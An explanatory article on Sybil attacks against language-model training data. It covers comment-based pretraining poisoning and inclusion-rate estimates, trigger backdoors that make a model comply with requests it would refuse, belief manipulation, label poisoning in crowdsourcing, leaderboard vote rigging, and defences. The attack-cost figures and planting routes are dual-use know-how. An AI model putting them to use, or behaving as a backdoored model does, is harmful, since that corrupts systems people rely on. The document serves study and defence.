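# Sybil attacks on crowd-sourced and social-media training data, and how moderation and data quotas limit them

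## What is a Sybil attack, and why is training data open to it?

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that a system counts as independent people. This gives the party the influence of a crowd, for instance in a poll, a product rating or an online debate. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Computer scientists first used the term for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another, and it soon spread to social media. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (Kayes and Iamnitchi, 2015) lists cases in which people used multiple identities to decide an electronic vote, make a piece of media look popular and manipulate search results.

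Sybil attacks can now also target the training data of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies train these models on posts, comments, labels and ratings that strangers write, and anyone with enough fake accounts can write some of that text. A fake account here means any account used in a Sybil attack, whether the attacker created, bought or hijacked it.

### Douceur's argument

The standard statement of the problem comes from John Douceur of Microsoft Research, whose *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity, the actual participant at the other end of a connection, from an identity, the name under which that participant appears. A system can detect only identities. Peer-to-peer networks give the same job to several participants so that one bad participant cannot spoil it, but this redundancy gives no protection if all the chosen identities belong to a single entity.

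A system can use a trusted agency, its own tests, or reports from other participants to tell whether two identities belong to different entities. A trusted agency solves the problem if it gives each entity exactly one identity. Douceur's paper examines what happens in systems without such an agency.

A system can directly test whether two participants are distinct only by asking them to do something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit or storing two large blocks of data. Such a test measures resources, which participants have in unequal amounts. By Douceur's first lemma, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system is willing to admit can present ρ identities. For example, if joining a network takes as much computing as an old laptop can do in a minute, a party with the computing power of 500 old laptops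 can join 500 times. The operator could make the puzzle harder, but that would shut out people with old laptops.

That is the best case for the system, because it assumes everybody takes the test at the same time. If participants can join one after another, the attacker can pass the test, free the computer and pass it again under a new name. Douceur's second lemma is that the number of identities then has no upper limit. A puzzle at sign-up therefore only slows the attacker down. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a system can keep checking that the data is still stored, but this ties up most of each honest participant's disk.

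Vouching does not prevent the attack either. If a forum admits anyone for whom five members vouch, a party that gets five accounts in by passing the ordinary test can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain identities if honest members do their checking at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of five. With 1,000 honest members, that makes 200 identities. Extra identities also shrink any safety margin. If each bad participant can present ten identities, a system that can tolerate bad behaviour from 20% of its identities can tolerate it from only about 2% of its participants.

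Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions he considers unrealistic for a large network. All participants would need nearly equal resources, and all checks would have to happen at once across the whole system. If the system relies on vouching, it would also have to require vouches from more participants than there are bad ones.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a social media platform is run by a company that could act as the authority. It could demand a passport or other proof that each account belongs to a distinct person. Most platforms ask for much less, typically an email address or a phone number, and one person can obtain several of either. The sign-up check therefore puts a price on each account, and the first lemma applies with money in place of computing power. If an account costs *c* to create and keep, a party with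 a budget of *B* can hold *B*/*c* accounts. The platform cannot raise *c* very far without losing ordinary users.

Douceur also warned about systems that rely implicitly on another organization's identity checks. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the body that assigns those addresses, and a change in how that body works can break the network's security. Similarly, an AI developer that trains on a platform's posts relies on account checks that it did not design and cannot inspect.

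### How strangers' contributions enter a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, extract the text, filter out harmful or poor material and remove duplicates. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns a broad base of information from this material. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers can do this by showing it worked examples, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those that people do not. After release, developers often gather feedback from users and update the model again.

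Strangers contribute training data at nearly every stage. The largest share comes from scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and data from OpenAI's own crawler. OpenAI lists "community and general-interest sites" among the most relevant sites its crawler visited. The crawled material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, so a post can enter a training set years after somebody wrote it. Meta trains its models on publicly shared posts from its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, along with public and licensed data.

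Platforms also sell access to what their users write. Reddit, a large discussion site, reportedly signed deals with Google and OpenAI worth $60 million a year, according to Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI*. This gives the platform a commercial reason to keep its conversations human, though perhaps not a strong one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Reddit's "other revenue", mainly data licensing, was $36 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with $690 million from advertising. Investors do seem to care about licensing, though. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes a record fall in Reddit's shares after the company announced no new licensing agreements.

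AI companies may be starting to rely less on scraping and more on licensing. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit planned to start testing a logged-in-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its content. OpenAI says that its crawler does not enter password-protected pages, so a login wall would make licences more important. It would do little about fake accounts, because they can log in too.

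Attackers can also use labels and ratings to influence training data. A label is a short judgement attached to a piece of data, for example that a comment is abusive or that a photograph shows a dog. Paid workers and volunteers supply many of them, and Meta notes that the labels on its data can include human ratings. Ordinary users also contribute training data. OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and Meta trains on people's interactions with its AI features. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that developers may deliberately draw the data for instruction training and human feedback from a large number of participants. Having many participants is valuable when they are who they seem to be.

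A Sybil attack exploits systems that count each account as a separate person, and labeling is the clearest example. If a company gives the same comment to five workers and keeps the majority answer, it relies on redundancy as Douceur's networks did, and whoever controls three of the five accounts decides the label. Pretraining involves no vote, but the model learns to predict its text, so a claim that recurs in thousands of documents will generally influence it more than a claim that appears once. The platform where the text was posted has already counted accounts as people, through its posting limits and readers' votes.

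### What an attacker can plant

Data poisoning means planting data so that a model trained on it behaves as the planter wants. NIST describes it as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. It says large models are exposed because they train on so much data from such diverse sources, and warns that poisoned data may be very difficult to find in a large collection.

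A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one of NIST's examples, the trigger is a word or phrase that makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Anyone who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong, and only people who know the trigger can use the backdoor.

In belief manipulation, the attacker wants the model to favour a claim, product or side whenever the subject comes up, without needing a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used short planted exchanges in which somebody asks whether Citroën or Renault is better on rough roads and is told Citroën. A model trained on enough of these may recommend Citroën to people who have never seen them. Belief manipulation is harder to recognise in the data than a backdoor because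 real people hold and post such opinions, and often the only false thing about a planted comment is the impression that an independent person wrote it.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Graf and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, and the same assumption suits Sybil attacks on training data in general. The attacker can use public websites like any other visitor and can automate that use. It has no access to the developer's code, computers, training data or finished model, and it does not know which pages the developer's crawler will copy. But it can download the filtering tools that some developers publish and run its own text through them.

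The attacker's influence is therefore indirect and depends on chance, because only some fraction of its posts ends up in a training set. It can make up for a low success rate by posting more, and since platforms limit what each account can do, having more accounts lets it post more. A fairly small number of successes may be enough. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor.

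The assumption leaves out several stronger attackers, such as a dishonest employee of the AI company, a thief with access to its servers, or a supplier who delivers an already corrupt model. Neither moderation nor limits on accounts would stop any of them.

### Related practices that are not Sybil attacks

One person's thousands of comments may well affect a model, but if they all appear under one name, they are not a Sybil attack, because nobody mistakes them for the work of several people. A moderator can remove them all by closing one account, and a developer can limit that account's share of the data. The definition does not depend on automation. Forty accounts that one person runs by hand, each posing as a different individual, are a Sybil attack, while one openly labelled bot is not.

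Other attackers poison data through websites that they own. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads the pages later. NIST describes how an attacker can buy a domain on such a list and replace its content, without having to pose as a crowd. The publisher of the dataset can guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, which the downloader then checks for a match. That check would not catch a fake account's comment that was already on the page when the publisher took the fingerprint. A single account can also poison data by editing Wikipedia, but Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection.

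Honest people who coordinate openly also fall outside the definition. If a patients' group asks its 2,000 members to write about their illness and all of them do, the posts come from as many people as they appear to. Those posts could still have the same effect on a model as posts from 2,000 fake accounts, and software that looks for bursts of similar posts might flag both. Paid posters are harder to classify. When a company hires real people to write from their own accounts, each account belongs to a distinct person, but the opinions are not independent. Kayes and Iamnitchi classify mischief by hired crowd workers separately from Sybil attacks. This distinction is useful because even a perfect check for distinct humans would let paid posters through.

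A fake account's post can also influence a chatbot without any training. Many chatbots search the web and read pages while they compose an answer, so a planted comment may affect answers within hours of being posted. NIST treats this as a separate class of attack. The effect ends when the page changes or the chatbot stops retrieving it, whereas text used in training stays in the model after the original post has disappeared.

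### Moderation and data quotas

Moderation and data quotas directly limit the number of fake accounts and what each can achieve. In moderation, a platform's software, staff or volunteers remove accounts and posts. A data quota caps how much data one account or source may contribute, or how much influence it may have.

Moderation and data quotas both limit how much an attacker can contribute. If a quota allows each account *k* contributions, an attacker with budget *B* and a cost of *c* per account can make at most *kB*/*c* contributions. Moderation raises *c*, because the attacker has to replace the accounts it loses, and also removes some contributions directly. A quota lowers *k*. In a hypothetical case, a budget of $10,000, a cost of $2 per account and a quota of 20 posts allow 100,000 posts. Halving the quota or doubling the cost reduces that to 50,000. Quotas also restrict honest people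 who write a lot, and on many forums they supply much of the material that a developer wants.

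## How does text posted by fake accounts reach a training set?

Most planted posts never reach a training set. The chance that one attempt to plant text succeeds is its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate it, and applied the method to the comments that readers leave under blog posts, news articles and other web pages. HALFLIFE multiplies three factors:

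P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it. The added text is captured if it remains after a crawler copies the page and software extracts the readable part. It is not filtered out if the page then passes the checks a developer uses to select training material. Each factor applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. Website owners control the first factor, and crawler operators and AI developers control the other two.

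### From the comment box to the training set

Graf and colleagues took 200 files from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl, which gave them 181,857 web pages. They searched each page's code for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

The researchers replaced the existing comments in the copied pages with planted ones, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites or their users. The planted comments were short questions and answers, like the exchange about Citroën and Renault, and averaged 37.5 words. In a separate test, the researchers installed the blogging software WordPress on their own machines with its default settings. Automated tools could post comments there without logging in, and a test comment appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

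Extraction strips menus, buttons and other clutter from web pages. Resiliparse, an extraction program used to build several open training collections, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The pages then went through filters from Dolma 3, the open collection behind the Olmo 3 language models. The first filters apply simple rules about a page's address, length, symbols and repetition, and 28.8% of pages passed. The language filter keeps pages that software rates at least 65% likely to be English and that contain at least two very common English words. Of the remaining pages, 40.4% passed. Finally, a classifier scored each page for quality, and 47.1% of the pages still left met the threshold for their topic. The table shows how many of a million attempts remain after each stage.

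| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, and the inclusion probability comes to 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%.

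### How many attempts does an attacker need?

In earlier work, 250 planted documents in the training set were enough for a backdoor. Getting that many included would take an attacker about 187,000 attempts at an inclusion probability of 0.13%, or about 167,000 at 0.15%. Graf and colleagues say that even with a lower probability, the attacker would need to target between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

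These figures probably overstate the work involved, because they include attempts on pages with no comments, which an attacker can skip. A comment on a page that has a comment section has a 3.9% chance of inclusion, so 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments. The attacker could also skip non-English pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training collection, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents meet the same 65% threshold for English. Almost exactly the same share passed Graf and colleagues' language filter, so the filter probably removes pages because of their main language rather than anything in the comment. On English pages alone, about 2,600 comments might be enough.

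Other omissions make the attack look easier than it is. The sample contains only pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so the estimate ignores the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted. That chance could be large. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, but the site was growing much faster than the archive.

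The estimate also doesn't account for spam protection on the website's own server, which can't be detected from a copied page. If sites blocked nine out of ten planted comments, the attacker would have to post 63,000 instead of 6,300.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But 0.13% is an upper limit, because an attacker would reach it only by trying every page in the crawl. DFRLab puts a monthly crawl at roughly 2 billion items, and 3.4% of those would be 68 million pages with comments, so a realistic attack would be far smaller.

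### Why do the filters let planted comments through?

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. The filters score whole pages, and a 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a long article. In another experiment, a language model revised planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The revisions did not significantly improve survival, which is consistent with the idea that a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it.

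The filters would probably miss planted text even if they examined it separately. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Poison Fountain, which serves crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Human reviewers found errors in 69.6% of a sample of its text documents. Yet the quality classifier used for DCLM, another open training collection, rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Other filters removed much of the text, mostly because of a rule that most words must contain a letter, but that rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate.

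Checking facts would be harder than checking format, and might not help much. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models, none among the strongest now available, to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Belief manipulation also often consists of opinion, with no factual error to find.

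Graf and colleagues found that adding a deduplication step made no difference to survival, even though a Sybil attack repeats one message under many names. They do not explain why, but the likely reason is that the step compared whole documents. An attacker who posts one comment under 500 different articles creates 500 different documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further step for Dolma 3 that cuts repeated passages within documents, but only if they are at least 500 bytes long. A comment of 37.5 words takes up roughly 230 bytes, so on its own it is too short to be cut.

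A developer could deduplicate the comments themselves to catch an attacker who copies and pastes, but an attacker with a language model can word every comment differently. Poison Fountain already works this way. Among 2,000 documents that Zhang and colleagues collected from it, every error that the reviewers confirmed appeared exactly once.

### Which planted text gets lost?

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach training sets. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. This is because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl copies the page without running them.

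The team then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. This time most slots filled, but 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read from the page. About 6% contained readable text, but it was only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, with nothing written by advertisers.

DFRLab found the same obstacle in Glassbridge, a group of websites that distribute Chinese state media. Glassbridge pages load their articles by script, so Common Crawl stored the pages without the article text. The network's press releases did not depend on scripts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce one of them almost word for word. Comments generally don't depend on scripts either, because most comment software puts them directly in the page.

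Planted text can also disappear when developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and then checked for four kinds of planted text:

- **Garbled answers after a trigger** survived in 1.2% of documents.
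- **Repeated instructions after a trigger** survived in 1.0%.
- **Harmful answers after a trigger** survived in 70.0%, but the trigger itself survived in only 6.7%.
- **Claims that one brand or company is better than another** survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting therefore seems to be a good defence against backdoors, which need an exact trigger, but a weak one against belief manipulation. It could turn one commenter's opinion into a plain statement in encyclopedic prose, which may make a model more likely to adopt the claim, though this study did not test that.

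### Pages that accept comments without an account

An attacker often does not need fake accounts to post comments. In the appendix to their paper, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comment systems, and 84,429 of them (23%) had forms that allow posting without an account. The 3.4% figure comes from a much smaller sample, with only about 6,200 pages with comments, so the 23% share is only a rough guide to that sample.

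Most of the open pages used WordPress, which appeared on 85% of the pages with comments. About a fifth of WordPress pages accepted comments without an account, compared with only about 5% of pages that used phpBB or vBulletin, two common forum programs.

On an open page, an attacker can pose as a new person by typing a new name, so the cost *c* of a fake identity is almost zero. Bans, per-account quotas and identity checks don't work there because there are no accounts. If 23% also holds for a crawl of 2 billion pages, about 15 million pages have open comment forms, and an attacker might need only 6,300 comments. Account-based defences can protect social media platforms and most forums, but an attacker who only wants to get text into a web crawl can avoid those sites.

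Website owners can also approve comments by hand, limit how many arrive from one internet address, use software that flags repetitive comments, or require accounts. Many of these pages run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect a large share of them. That change would also make it harder for honest readers to leave a single comment on a small blog.

### Would other developers' pipelines give the same result?

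HALFLIFE's 0.13% comes from one open set of filters, and other sets give considerably different results. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through their own reconstructions of three pipelines. C4, an older collection, kept 15.3% of the pages, the more recent FineWeb kept 8.7%, and DCLM kept only 0.2%. If pages with comments pass the filters at the same rates as other pages, an attacker would need about 1,600 comments to get 250 documents into C4, 2,900 for FineWeb and 125,000 for DCLM. These figures ignore comments lost during extraction, and the DCLM figure is very uncertain because only about four pages survived.

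The choice of extraction program also affects which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to the output of three extraction programs. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one program. An attacker who tests planted text against one developer's published tools therefore learns little about its chances with other developers. But Li and colleagues also found that combining the three outputs can yield up to 71% more text without hurting performance on standard tests. Developers who are running short of text may well combine outputs, which would give each planted comment more than one chance to enter the training set.

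One real case suggests that simulations of this kind are roughly accurate. Nepenthes is a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb had together captured 36 pages from one such maze. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages. Their reconstructed pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so they would have expected about one to survive. One page is weak evidence, and it came from a website that its owner controlled.

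Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than the open ones. DFRLab notes that Meta does its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring. It tested Llama 3.1 by giving it the opening sentences of known propaganda articles. The model completed one article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not do the same for articles from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

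Models for less widely used languages may be more exposed than these English results suggest because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker could more easily make planted text a large share of the available text in such a language.

### Data licensed from platforms

HALFLIFE covers only crawled pages, but developers also buy text directly from platforms such as Reddit. This route may become more important as more websites restrict crawling. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained and critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

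A licence could make each planted post more likely to reach the developer. On the open web, the first two factors in HALFLIFE eliminate nearly 98% of attempts, but they would hardly matter on a discussion platform, where almost every page is designed to collect posts. If the platform hands over its posts as database records, the developer also doesn't have to extract the text from web pages. The inclusion probability then depends mainly on whether the platform removes the post before handing over the data and how strictly the developer filters what it receives.

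The second of these could make a large difference. Suppose moderators catch half of the planted posts before the handover. If the developer's filters then pass 5.5% of the rest, as in Graf and colleagues' study, an attacker needs about 9,100 posts to get 250 documents into the training set. If the developer trusts the platform and its filters pass half of the remaining posts, the attacker needs only 1,000. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a developer should not relax its filters just because it has paid for the data.

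Licensing helps defenders because every post comes from an account. The platform knows when the account was created, what else it posted and whether moderators have acted against it. A scraped blog comment usually comes with only a name that the commenter typed. If the licence gives the developer access to some of this account data, the developer can cap each account's contribution or leave out suspicious accounts. It can also ask the platform to report later removals. The attacker has to pay for accounts and keep them active, which it could avoid on an open blog.

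### Can developers stop planted comments in the pipeline?

Graf and colleagues propose three defences for developers but did not test any of them. The simplest is to remove comments before training or filter them separately from the rest of the page. The tools for this already exist. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content. Trafilatura, the extraction program used for FineWeb, includes comments by default but lets the user exclude them.

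Removing comments would probably stop most of the attack that HALFLIFE simulates, if the software recognises them. They may be difficult to recognise on the 28% of comment pages in Graf and colleagues' appendix that use a generic form instead of a well-known system. The developer would also lose useful text, such as corrections to an article or answers to readers' questions. Removal would not work for forums and social media, where users' posts are the content the developer wants.

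A second defence uses provenance, meaning information about where text came from. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or flag them for closer checks. This targets the pages that account-based defences cannot protect. However, it would penalise many small blogs with good articles, and an attacker could move to sites that require accounts, though it would then have to pay for the accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest another provenance signal, watching for people who publicly announce their poisoning tools. This can help against a known website, but a covert campaign spread over thousands of comment sections would not be announced.

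The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag new user-written text as higher risk. On an active page this would flag nearly everything, because honest readers also comment between crawls. It seems more useful for old pages, where a burst of comments years after publication is unusual. A developer could also look for similar bursts across many unrelated sites, which no single website owner can see. The comparison requires at least two crawls of each page, and an attacker could avoid being flagged by commenting on new articles.

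## How do fake accounts corrupt crowd-sourced labels and user feedback?

A fake label or rating is more likely to be used than a planted blog comment, because the attacker submits it directly to the company that collects the data. It normally counts unless the company rejects the account. The attacker's main obstacle is the other contributors, because companies often combine several people's answers before relying on them.

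### Majority voting

When a platform lets workers choose their own tasks and keeps the majority answer of five, an attacker with three fake accounts can decide the label of any item. If the platform instead assigns each item to five workers drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the chance that all three fake accounts receive a particular item is about one in 17 million.

Random assignment therefore forces the attacker to control a large share of the pool. Suppose that honest workers are always right, that fake workers all give the same wrong answer, and that fake workers make up a fraction *f* of a large pool. The attacker wins an item if at least three of its five workers are fake, which has the probability

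10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

If 20% of the accounts in the pool are fake, the attacker decides the label on about 6% of items. If 40% are fake, the attacker decides about 32%. The table compares these figures with those for a platform that collects eleven labels per item.

| Fake workers in the pool | Items lost with 5 labels each | Items lost with 11 labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
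| 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

Extra labels work well against a small attacker but poorly against a large one, and they more than double the cost of labelling. Once most workers are fake, extra labels help the attacker. These figures also underestimate the attacker's success, because honest workers make mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two fake workers who give the wrong answer win the majority vote whenever one of the three honest workers also gets it wrong.

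### Estimating which workers are reliable

Majority voting gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979 and is still widely used, estimates each worker's reliability without knowing the right answers. It starts with a guess at each label, such as the majority answer, and measures how often each worker agrees with the guesses. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to workers who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

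For yes-or-no questions, each worker gets one score for how often they answer yes when the true answer seems to be yes, and another for how often they answer no when it seems to be no. If both scores are 0.9, the worker's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If both are 0.6, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. One worker at 0.9 outweighs five at 0.6 who disagree, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6, which is less than 9.

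This works well when workers make mistakes independently, but the method measures agreement, and fake workers can agree with each other. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two honest and three fake workers. One honest worker answers six questions correctly but matches the majority on only two, while one fake worker answers six questions mostly wrongly and matches the majority on all six. A method that starts from the majority answers would give the fake worker more weight in the next round.

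High scores also reduce the number of fake workers an attacker needs. Suppose two fake workers with scores of 0.95 choose the wrong label, and three honest workers with scores of 0.8 choose the correct one. The fake workers multiply the odds of the wrong label by 19², or 361, while the honest workers multiply the odds of the correct label by 4³, or 64, so the attacker wins the item with two of the five labels.

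### How much damage can fake workers do?

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, calculated which labels would do the most damage to the Dawid-Skene method. Their fake workers agreed with honest workers on items whose final label they were unlikely to change, which raised their reliability scores, and used the extra influence on items where the result was closer. In one dataset, 64 people had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. Two fake workers who labelled 250 photographs each changed more than 10% of the final labels. When 27% of workers were fake, they changed nearly half. Fake workers who always disagreed with the honest result had little effect, because the method gave them low scores.

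The attack changed at most about 2% of the results on a set of tweets with 20 labels each. It assumed that the attacker could see all the honest workers' labels, which few platforms would allow. When the attacker could see fewer of them, the attack was weaker but still did better than simpler strategies.

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight ways of combining labels when between 10% and 60% of workers were fake. In the first test, the fake workers always gave the wrong answer and knew nothing about the other labels. The accuracy of majority voting fell steadily as the number of fake workers grew. Most methods that estimate workers' reliability held up better at first, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero once fake workers made up more than 40% to 50% of the total, probably because the methods had come to treat the fake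 workers as the reliable ones.

The researchers also tested fake workers who answered most questions correctly and lied only about chosen items. Dawid-Skene, among the best methods against indiscriminate attacks, was among the worst against this one. Adding fake workers raised its overall accuracy because they labeled everything else well. A company that monitored only overall accuracy would see an improvement while the attacker corrupted the labels on the chosen items. This attack suits belief manipulation, where the attacker may want to change the labels on only one product or slogan. A neural network that learns how to combine the labels resisted most of the attacks best, and more labels per item generally helped every method.

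Numerical labels have the same weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on "truth discovery" methods, which average workers' numbers and give more weight to workers who are usually close to the average. In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from -100 to 100. When 10% of workers were fake, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, or a typical shift of about 10 points.

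Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the answers to each question by size, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. The second worked better, but it relies on the platform knowing how many workers are fake. When 30% of workers were fake, the first defence still left a squared error of 14.57 in a set of temperature forecasts, which is a typical shift of about 4 degrees.

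### Finding groups of similar workers

Yuan and colleagues use the fake workers' agreement to find them. Their system, SADU, compares every pair of workers who have answered some of the same questions. If two workers share *n* questions, their similarity is

R(n) × (agreements − disagreements) / n, where R(n) = 2/(1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1

R(n) reduces the weight of small overlaps, with a value of 0.13 for one shared question and about 0.86 for ten. SADU repeatedly merges the most similar groups of workers until the remaining groups are no more alike than a fake and an honest worker would be by chance.

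The platform then tests each group with a few questions whose answers it already knows. A few are enough because the platform can combine the test answers of all the workers in a group. The experiments used ten test questions, whereas one earlier approach needed about 30% of all questions to be tests. However, workers can make hidden test questions less effective by colluding.

In simulations with 60% fake workers and four possible answers per question, majority voting got about 25% of labels right. Removing the workers that SADU flagged raised accuracy to between 70% and 100%, depending on how accurate the honest workers were. SADU also worked well on answers from three real labelling projects after the researchers added fake workers.

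The researchers also found a real attack on ChinaCrowds, a crowdsourcing platform, where one attacker controlled seven of the twelve workers on a task. SADU first ran after ten of the twelve had submitted answers, and it flagged seven of them, six of whom were fake. It then classified the last two workers correctly. The six fake workers shared a bank account, so a simple check of payment details might have exposed them. The attacker may have been more interested in the pay than in corrupting the labels.

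SADU is less accurate when only about 10% of workers are fake, because the fake workers rarely answer the same questions. That matters less for majority voting, since so few fake workers can seldom outvote the honest ones. Fake workers who lie only about chosen items are probably a bigger problem, because they would agree with honest workers on almost all items, and SADU might well place them in an honest group. Yuan and colleagues did not focus on strategic attacks, but they suggest using other information about the accounts to find these workers.

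### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI models by votes from ordinary users. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Though collected for ranking, these votes have the same form as the human preferences that developers use in post-training, and LMArena has published more than 100,000 of them.

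The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert votes into scores, assuming that a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). To rig the vote, an attacker first has to work out which models wrote the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time from the words it used.

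They then simulated attacks on a copy of Chatbot Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them because the model rarely appeared in the random pairings. Lower-ranked models had received fewer votes and were easier to move. Raising the 129th-ranked model four places took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

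An attacker can waste fewer prompts by voting on every pair, including those without its own model, because a loss for a close rival also helps. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a similar copy of the records in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. With 20,000 rigged votes, their method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on its own model. The attacker in this test could see the models' names. In a more realistic but much smaller simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the average gain was three to five places.

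The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Rigged votes equal to less than 2% of the total raised many models by two or three places, and 10% raised some by as many as 20. An attacker whose model is unusually good in one language doesn't need to recognise it, because they can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. This would be hard to detect, since every vote reflects a real difference in quality. The live leaderboard has far more votes than this dataset, so the same gains there would probably take more rigged votes.

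Very few votes can also change the top positions in a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can be enough. The removed votes were the most influential ones, so an attacker who adds votes would usually need more.

### Which defences did leaderboards test and adopt?

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the cost of an attack that needs *N* actions when each account may perform *m*:

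total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the recognition software

The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. The researchers estimate that the software costs $440. Without limits, one account is enough, and the software is almost the only cost. If each account may submit 100 prompts, submitting 206,000 prompts requires 2,060 accounts.

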